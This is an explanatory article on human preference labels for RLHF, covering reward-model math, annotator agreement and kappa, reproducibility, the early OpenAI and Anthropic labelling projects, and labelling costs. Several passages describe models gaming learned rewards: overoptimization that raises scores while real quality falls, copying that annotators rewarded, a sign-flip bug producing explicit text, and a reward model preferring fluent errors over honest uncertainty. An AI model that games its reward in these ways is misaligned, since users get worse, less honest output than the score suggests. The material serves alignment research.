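# Human preference labels for training language models: cost, disagreement and reproducibility

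## How human preference labels are collected and what it means to reproduce them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. A person, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of responses that people pick. Annotators hired through an open online platform are called crowdworkers, and those hired through a vendor or a laboratory are called contractors.

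Developers rely on preference labels when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as when judging which of two replies to a worried user is kinder. Comparing answers is also much easier than writing them, which Lambert, in *Preference Data*, gives as a core reason why the labels work so well. But the labels are expensive, annotators often contradict one another and sometimes themselves, and few teams publish enough for anyone else to collect the same labels again. How much these problems matter depends on how the labels are used.

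The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the clip that came closer to a goal described in a sentence or two. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. Having a person score every move would have been far too expensive, so the researchers trained a second model on the choices and used it to score behavior the contractors never saw. OpenAI and other laboratories later applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. It is now one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three kinds of training that follow initial training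 on text: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer.

### From one choice to a trained model

Each preference label carries little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked "Do you know who the South African president is?", Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, named Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, the label consists of the prompt, the two answers and which one the annotator preferred. It does not record whether the annotator knew that Zuma had left office or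 simply liked the longer reply.

Many labelling interfaces record which response an annotator prefers and how strongly. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work has no midpoint, so annotators must prefer one response. Some interfaces instead have annotators rate each response by itself, which is a different task. Lambert notes that before training, developers commonly reduce the comparison grades to a winner and a loser, called the "chosen" and "rejected" responses. "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be right, or both may be wrong.

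The responses usually come from the model developers are training, or a close relative of it. Labels on such responses are called on-policy data. Models differ in their writing habits, so labels on another model's output may give little information about the mistakes the model in training tends to make.

The labels then go into a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, a score for a given response to a given prompt. Scores and choices meet in the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

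$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If one response scores 1 point higher, the probability that it is preferred is 73%, and at 3 points higher it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

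Training starts from scores that are more or less arbitrary and corrects them label by label. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for each label

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model scores GPT-4's answer 1.5 and Flan's answer 0.5. The gap of 1 gives the annotator's choice, GPT-4's answer, a predicted probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had picked Flan's answer instead, the predicted probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The unexpected label would also have changed the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap would have had a magnitude of 0.73 rather than 0.27. A careless click on an easy pair can therefore outweigh a correct one.

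Now let 100 annotators compare the same two responses, and let 84 choose A. The average loss is lowest when the formula gives exactly 0.84, which happens at a gap of ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. A unanimous vote would have driven the gap up without limit. The 16 dissenters therefore do leave a trace, but only as a smaller gap. (In real datasets a pair rarely has more than a few labels, and the reward model has to estimate such gaps from similar pairs.)

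In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. The usual objective is

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the first term is the average score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was at the start. The KL divergence measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses, and β sets the price of moving away. Developers need this brake because the reward model is only an approximation. Training too hard against it leads to overoptimization: the score keeps rising while people's real preference for the output falls.

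The value of β also affects how often the trained model gives the response that only a minority of annotators preferred. The ideal solution of the objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If a model can give only responses A and B and starts out giving them equally often, then with the gap of 1.66 and β = 1, it ends up answering A 84% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred A. With the same labels and β = 0.5, it answers A about 96% of the time.

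Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which inserts the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains on the labels directly. DPO keeps the formula's assumption, which Liu and colleagues single out, that the same probabilities apply whoever gives the label. One refinement gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores, so that a careless annotator's predicted choices are closer to 50-50. This allows for differences in care but still assumes that all reliable annotators would rank the responses in the same order.

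### Agreement rate and kappa

Researchers who want to know how good a set of labels is usually begin with the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators make the same choice. If two people label 100 pairs and choose alike on 70, the rate is 70%. That sounds better than it is, since two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

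$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree 70% of the time and chance would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

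The chance level depends on how often each annotator uses each answer, and so on how the researchers code the answers. Suppose that two annotators agree on 70% of comparisons and each picks the longer response 80% of the time. If the answers are coded as "left" or "right" and the positions are random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40. If they are coded as "longer" or "shorter", chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% and kappa falls to 0.06. Kappas from two studies are comparable only if both studies computed chance agreement in the same way.

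### Why agreement cannot tell error from taste

If each annotator independently errs 16% of the time on questions like the one about the South African president, where one response is plainly better, two annotators will agree about 73% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.84² + 0.16².

Now suppose annotators compare pairs of short poems about a goldfish. Nobody makes a mistake, but on every pair 84% of the population prefers one poem and 16% prefers the other. The probability that two randomly drawn annotators agree, because both are in the majority or both in the minority, is again 0.84² + 0.16², about 73%. Kappa is also the same as in the president example, and so is the gap of 1.66 that a reward model would learn. But the 16% in the president example are label noise, answers that the annotators would take back on careful reflection, while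 the 16% in the poem example are sincere preferences.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this limit is general. When labels are anonymous and the interface forces a choice, the data determine only the average direction of preference, not its causes. Collecting more labels does not help, because the rival explanations predict exactly the same data. Their analysis also covers people who see no difference and guess because the interface doesn't let them choose a tie. If 68% of people prefer A and the other 32% guess at random, the split is again 84 to 16.

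Asking the same annotator again breaks the deadlock. Test-retest agreement, the rate at which one annotator gives the same answer to the same item on a later occasion, differs in the three cases:

| Source of the 84-16 split | Two annotators agree | One annotator repeats the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A; each errs 16% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| 84% prefer A, 16% prefer B; nobody errs | 73% | 100% |
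| 68% prefer A; 32% see no difference and guess | 73% | 84% |

Saravanan and colleagues express the comparison as a formula, in which the rate at which people contradict each other minus the rate at which they contradict themselves equals half the variance, between people, of their average answer (with A counted as +1 and B as −1). In the table, this difference is 0 for errors, 27 percentage points for taste and 11 for the mixed case. A "no preference" button would show directly what share of people are guessing. These distinctions matter because a developer would want to average out errors, but might give different answers to people with different tastes.

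The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are linked only by the annotator's lasting disposition, and this assumption is easy to break. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are. A lasting disposition also isn't always a matter of taste. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way both times is counted as having a firm view, and the authors accept that a stable difference may reflect a different reading of the task.

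Their experiments used only synthetic data. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had already tried a similar idea on people in *Consistency is Key*. They proposed that an item is subjective if annotators disagree but each repeats their own answer, and ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled if annotators disagree and also change their answers. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled items from four language tasks twice, two weeks apart. None of the tasks was preference labelling. Two researchers then sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. These categories did not explain the patterns of agreement, and the researchers' own agreement on them was low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. The study was small, but it suggests that repeating questions measures how much of a disagreement lasts without identifying its cause.

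Finding the cause of a disagreement takes other evidence. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels, and later judged the explanations, including their own. Errors were often hidden among legitimate differences. Some researchers call the legitimate differences "variation" instead of "disagreement". *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. Even when the differences are legitimate, choices between two responses do not reveal which groups of people hold which views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying these groups and their views requires rankings of three or more responses.

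### Four meanings of "reproducible"

Calling preference labels reproducible can mean that the same person gives the same answer when asked again, that different people agree, that a new team collects similar labels, or that a model trained on the new labels behaves like one trained on the originals. Labels that are reproducible in one of these senses may not be in the others.

The most basic of these questions is whether the same person gives the same answer again, and it is the one researchers check least. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it. Many of the others had no reason to measure it, but 56 is still very few. RLHF assumes that a label reflects a stable preference, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this assumption holds much better for some tasks and annotators than for others.

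Most studies report agreement between different people. A low rate may come from errors, differing tastes or guesses, as the arithmetic above shows. A high rate can also mislead, because annotators who all favour the longer response, regardless of its content, will agree very well.

To collect similar labels, a new team needs the original team's prompts, responses, instructions and interface, as well as annotators of the same kind, but it seldom gets them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. On-policy data are even harder to reproduce, because the responses come from a particular version of a model, which outsiders may never have had. Without it, they can relabel the old responses if those were published, but they cannot generate new ones like them.

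The match between two studies also depends on what the new team compares. With an 84-16 split and one annotator per pair, two perfectly matched studies would give the same label only 73% of the time. If each team took the majority of three annotators, the figure would rise to 87%. If each used hundreds of annotators per pair and compared percentages, both would find something close to 84%. Even a faithful repetition can therefore be expected to match poorly on single labels. Conversely, two teams can each report 90% agreement among their own annotators and still end up with opposite labels, if one team tells annotators to favor thoroughness and the other tells them to favor brevity.

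Developers care most about how the trained model behaves, which depends only loosely on the labels. Independent labelling errors narrow the gap between two responses' scores, but the better response still scores higher if annotators are right more often than wrong. Two sets of labels can therefore differ in thousands of places and still train similar models. If annotators share a bias, however, the reward model learns it as if it were quality. Two reward models that predict annotators' choices equally well may also score unfamiliar responses differently, and reinforcement learning searches for high scores among such responses. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes the underlying mismatch: developers train a reward model to predict choices, but they want a better language model. To find out whether two trained models behave alike, developers usually have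 annotators compare the models' responses, which requires another round of preference labels.

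## The first large labelling projects at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic worked out how to collect preference labels for language models and described the work in four papers. OpenAI's first two projects mainly taught models to summarize. Its third produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Anthropic's project trained a chat assistant to be helpful and harmless. All four papers describe the annotators and their instructions in detail, which laboratories rarely did in later years.

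### How annotators came to reward copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. In two, the model had to continue a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it had to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Annotators working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four responses. Their instructions for Reddit summaries were a few lines long: a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

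To screen freelancers, Scale had a few trusted annotators label a large set of items, then made test questions from the items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these questions into the freelancers' ordinary work and removed freelancers who answered them badly. This can catch carelessness, but not shortcuts that the trusted annotators also take.

In the style tasks, annotators preferred the model trained with 5,000 labels to the original in 88% of cases for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. The summarization models used 60,000 labels and mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators still preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. They liked summaries consisting of the text's first three sentences even better.

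Annotators could reasonably reward copied text under the instructions, which penalized inaccuracy and did not mention copying, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. For the model that copied, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But copying is also very easy to check, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many annotators worked fast by mainly looking for copied sentences, without asking whether the summary got the point across.

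The agreement rates fit this explanation, since annotators who shared a shortcut would agree more with each other than with the researchers. On Reddit summaries, two annotators picked the same response out of four 46% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher only 38%. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time. On happy text, annotators agreed less with each other (38%) than with researchers (44%). (The paper's main text gives the 46% and the happy-text 38% as rates between annotators and researchers, but a more detailed appendix table assigns them to pairs of annotators.) The researchers labelled just 100 questions for this check and the margins of error reach five points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

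The problem was harder to spot because the team collected labels while the model was learning from them. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model. Annotators also had no way to warn the researchers when something went wrong. During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which annotators had been told to rate poorly. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. They later suggested that any annotator should be able to halt a run, as any worker can stop a Toyota production line.

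### Training annotators to agree with researchers

Several of the same researchers returned to Reddit posts a year later. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected labels in large batches, which gave them time to check quality before retraining the model. They also dealt with annotators directly. Before writing any instructions, they made many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired annotators. They then recruited more people through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge.

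New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of items. For some items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Pay was hourly, which removed one reason to hurry. After training, the researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, arranged occasional video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

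The task also changed so that annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss, and it meant annotators could no longer do the job just by matching sentences against the post. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence.

The new instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no fixed rule for weighing these against each other, and some pairs of summaries were still hard to compare. In one post, a woman who grew up without her mother worries about breaking down while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and about her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but mentioned doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite expressed.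 The other accurately reported that she expected to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, but left out the rest. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

The project produced 64,832 comparisons and took annotators thousands of hours. On one subset of pairs, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Across the training data, two annotators agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Dropping the annotators with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model, and including labels that annotators gave with little confidence worked better than leaving them out.

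In the 2020 project, annotators again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and this time the researchers looked into why. Of 20 cases they examined in which the preference was strong, the human-written summary left out a key point in 13 and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. The annotators had good reasons for their preference, so poor reference summaries probably caused some of the odd results on news in 2019. On Reddit posts, the 2019 annotators had preferred the opening sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but simple copying did badly with the 2020 annotators. Better training of the annotators may explain part of this change, but the researchers had also removed many poor human-written summaries from the data.

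*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale to label data for InstructGPT. The researchers again kept in close contact with the labellers, but made the screening more elaborate. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and some were sensitive. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. They also answered sensitive prompts, and their answers had to average about 6 out of 7. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

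These contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so there were many times more comparisons than prompts. But these 36 pairs all come from one person's reading of one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate labels, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

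### Who decides what "helpful" means

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers written instructions that explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length, with examples. A helpful response should not assume that "football" means the American game, and a truthful response to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise. When the criteria conflicted, labellers were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless response. They were to choose the other response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice.

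Those rules applied to the final evaluations. For the training labels, OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. If a user asked for a convincing article about a miracle cure that doesn't work, and one response supplied it while the other declined, a contractor following the training rule would choose the article. The same contractor following the evaluation rules would probably choose the refusal, and both labels would be correct. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that training a model to refuse involved design decisions they left for later. They said that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually did what the user asked, even when it could cause harm.

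Smaller points in the instructions may also have affected the model. OpenAI told contractors to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. The researchers suspected that the instruction had partly caused this hedging.

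In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because the researchers wanted to test a training method rather than define good behavior. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set with more checking. OpenAI, by contrast, had stopped asking contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", because the answer depended on guesses about how someone would use the text. It asked about specifics such as violent content instead.

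The crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at every turn. For the roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, they brought their own tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the roughly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response.

Anthropic recruited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and others through Upwork. About 20 people had produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers read their conversations and kept working with those who wrote in sophisticated and varied ways, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not screen workers for agreement. They had tried having crowdworkers review each other's choices, but those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because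 the responses were harder to tell apart, so selecting for agreement would have favored people who asked easy questions.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers some guidance rather than leaving them entirely to their own intuitions. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and discussed difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack. In a page of advanced instructions, it asked them to check plausible factual claims, distrust web links and favor polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests. The advice on facts had limited effect. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. OpenAI also gave its workers guidance, but said much more about how to weigh one criterion against another.

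In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, so these conversations tended to get worse turn by turn and rarely showed the model handling a provocation well. Bai and colleagues believed that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have annotators pick the better response. By the time of *Constitutional AI*, published at the end of 2022, Anthropic was still training its helpful models on crowdworkers' labels but had switched to AI feedback for harmlessness.

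### Why the agreement rates do not form a ranking

| Project | Who is compared | Task | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | Two annotators | Best of four | 46% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | Annotator and researcher | Best of four | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Better of two | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator and researcher | Better of two | 77% |
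| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened contractors | Ranking of several | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two unscreened contractors | Ranking of several | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworker and researcher | Better of two | 63% |

Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its staff 63% of the time, which its researchers called poor next to OpenAI's figures. The 73% reported for InstructGPT measures how often contractors agreed with each other, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's labels were ten points better. The error rate this implies for Anthropic's crowdworkers depends on how accurate the staff's labels were. If the staff were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 25% of the time.

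Agreement rates also depend on the number of options, because chance agreement is 25% with four responses and 50% with two. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 61% of Reddit items in 2019, when they chose among four responses, and on 73% in 2020, when they compared pairs. If every option is equally likely by chance, the kappas are nearly the same, at 0.48 and 0.46. Kappa between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Some of that gain may come from easier pairs, since the two projects used different summaries, but it is large enough to suggest that the hands-on training brought annotators closer to the researchers' view.

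The same people can agree at very different rates on easy and hard pairs. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest. That difference is larger than the gap between the InstructGPT and Anthropic agreement rates. When the OpenAI researchers discussed the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time. They also left out pairs on which either person was indifferent. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 examples from open-ended conversations. Its researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

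OpenAI hired and kept labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers, so their high agreement with researchers is partly due to selection. But selection can't fully explain the high agreement rates. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and its members agreed with each other more often (77%) than the screened labellers did (73%).

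Anthropic trained a useful reward model despite the low agreement rate. On a separate set of comparisons written by its researchers, the model scored the intended response higher 86% of the time. Its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which would be expected if training averaged out some individual mistakes. The worst failures concerned honesty. For a question about how US presidential elections work, the model scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues pointed out that people had written these answers, whereas the reward model was trained only on text from language models. The crowdworkers' habit of not checking facts may also have contributed.

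OpenAI tested more directly whether its reward models depended on particular people. It divided its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of these choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were in the training data. This suggests that the models had learned mostly preferences the contractors shared, although all the contractors worked for the same laboratory under the same instructions.

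### What the laboratories released

Ziegler and colleagues released code, a small version of their model, and some of their labels, which came from runs with a model six times larger. The 2020 project was the most open of the four, releasing all 64,832 comparisons, its evaluation data, and code for running its smaller models. Anthropic published its helpfulness data with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness data later. In 2025 other researchers re-labelled some of Anthropic's data under different instructions. Anthropic had already dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so the data doesn't include the closest calls.

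For InstructGPT, OpenAI published sample outputs and labelling instructions but not the comparisons, most of which involved customers' prompts. Lambert calls the instructions a popular example for teams writing their own, but they are the ones for the final evaluations. A team that followed them would tell its annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and would collect different labels from those used to train InstructGPT.

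Much of what the annotators knew was not in the written instructions. Stiennon and colleagues told their annotators that they would learn to weigh the six qualities through practice and feedback. In every project except the first, researchers also settled difficult cases with annotators in chat rooms. The papers describe these exchanges but do not reproduce them, apart from one Slack message that Anthropic printed. Another team could show new annotators the same pairs and written instructions, but would have to settle the difficult cases itself.

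## What preference data costs to buy

A smaller commercial contract for preference labels costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a batch delivered each week, according to Lambert. In the first weeks, the developer learns where annotators misread the instructions and narrows down what to ask for, and expects to discard more of these labels than later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, new labels should be visibly improving the model, but a team doing this for the first time may see no gain. It then has to spend the last weeks collecting labels on responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never went into a final model.

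### What drives the bill

Getting a contract can be hard because vendors can organize only a limited number of annotators and favor customers with large budgets or famous names. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Some delivered the labels they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. After making a deal, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. Buyers must book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and they often can't postpone the work if they realize that later labels would be more useful.

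Labels lose value as the language model changes, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The reward model usually learns from responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training goes on, the language model's responses become less like those, and the reward model scores them less accurately. One remedy is to collect fresh labels on the latest model's responses and retrain the reward model. Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

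The annotation bill is therefore a product of four numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{price per label} \times \text{labels per pair} \times \text{pairs per round} \times \text{rounds}$$

Suppose a label costs $5, three annotators label each pair, and each of six weekly rounds covers about 5,560 pairs. The total is $500,000, or $15 per pair. If the developer discards the first two rounds, it keeps about 22,000 pairs and has paid $22.50 for each. With one label per pair, the same money would have covered three times as many pairs, which is why Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one. (These numbers are only an illustration, since Lambert gives no price per label.)

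Discarding work can raise costs even more on crowdwork platforms. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers' labels nominally cost $40.98 per hundred. The researchers had to pay every worker but used only retained workers' answers, so a hundred usable labels cost $93.33. Local students were cheaper, at $68.75 per hundred.

### From hourly pay to the price of a label

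A label costs roughly the annotator's hourly pay multiplied by the time the label takes, plus the platform's or vendor's fee. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), researchers hired three annotators through the online platform Prolific at about $18 an hour. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid £9 an hour on the same platform, and its fee added a third to their bill. At $18 an hour, a two-minute label costs $0.60 in pay, or $0.80 with a one-third fee.

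Published prices for human preference labels mostly fall near or below that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on a mix of human and AI labels, estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. It used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that simulated annotators, put the price of a human label at about $0.30.

The most recent estimate is higher, at $1.30 per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the current price of human preference data. The paper derives it from a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Those workers tried to provoke harmful answers, so they had to hold a conversation as well as judge it. The estimate covers only labor and applies a 2022 price to 2026.

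Advertised pay is the best public guide to what contractors earn. On December 5, 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with typical pay between $35 and $150. At $50 an hour, a two-minute label costs $1.67 before the vendor adds its share. These jobs include writing, coding and other work besides preference labels. Pay also varies widely between platforms. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

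Annotators' pay can depend as much on where they live as on what they know. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese annotation service supplied two experts with master's degrees in law at $15 an hour and undergraduates at $7. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Annotators may also earn less than the advertised rate. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among their problems. Someone who works 30 hours at $50 an hour and trains for ten more unpaid hours averages $37.50 an hour.

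Expert labels cost several dollars each even when the experts work fast. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess AI-written legal documents, in some tasks by choosing the better of two. The median choice took 1.92 minutes. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through the data company Snorkel AI and $1,000 an hour for those from large law firms, which makes a label worth about $4 or $32. The $32 was not actually paid, because the law firm lawyers worked pro bono.

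Two minutes is a short time to compare two legal documents, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have used shortcuts, such as favoring the longer one. The model had written each document to one of three levels of quality, and the better documents were usually longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 comparisons. They estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better documents, beyond what chance would produce, was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, because thorough legal work is often longer. But a word count might reproduce part of the judgment for which a developer pays $32 a label.

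### Human and AI feedback

AI feedback was already far cheaper than human feedback in 2023, when Lee and colleagues at Google estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. The estimate is often quoted, but both prices are now out of date. They based the human price on Google Cloud's annotation rate of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words for a Reddit post with two summaries. For the AI price, they assumed that GPT-4 would process about 830 tokens (pieces of words) and generate 61, twice per label, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time. Their own labels came from a different model, PaLM 2. They left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling.

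*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Tencent, reports a much wider gap between the costs of human and AI labels. Three human labels on one pair cost ¥6.3, while GPT-3.5 could label all 36 pairs from a set of nine responses for ¥0.32. The paper puts the human cost for the 36 pairs at about ¥150, although 36 times ¥6.3 is ¥227. The AI labels were much worse, matching human checks 59% of the time overall and 48% on multiple-choice questions. After training on them, the model won more comparisons, but the share of its responses that people found satisfactory fell by 4.6%. Having the AI check final answers against known solutions raised the match to 68% and the cost to ¥0.35. With this change and some extra safety data, satisfaction rose by 2.1% instead.

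Hakimi and colleagues offer a newer comparison from April 2026, though not for preference labels. Their annotators decided whether German TikTok comments expressed hostility to immigrants. Human labels cost $0.083 per comment, and labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $0.001. The human cost is low because the comments had a median length of 14 words and the annotators answered two yes-or-no questions. The $0.083 is an average over comments that had one, three or six annotators. Dividing the $416 total by all 8,150 individual judgments gives about $0.05 per judgment.

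Using a stronger model can remove most of the saving from replacing human labellers. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), paying three crowdworkers to label opinions about particular aspects of something cost £0.41 per example. The researchers estimated $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive model, and at most $0.0025 for a model run on their own hardware.

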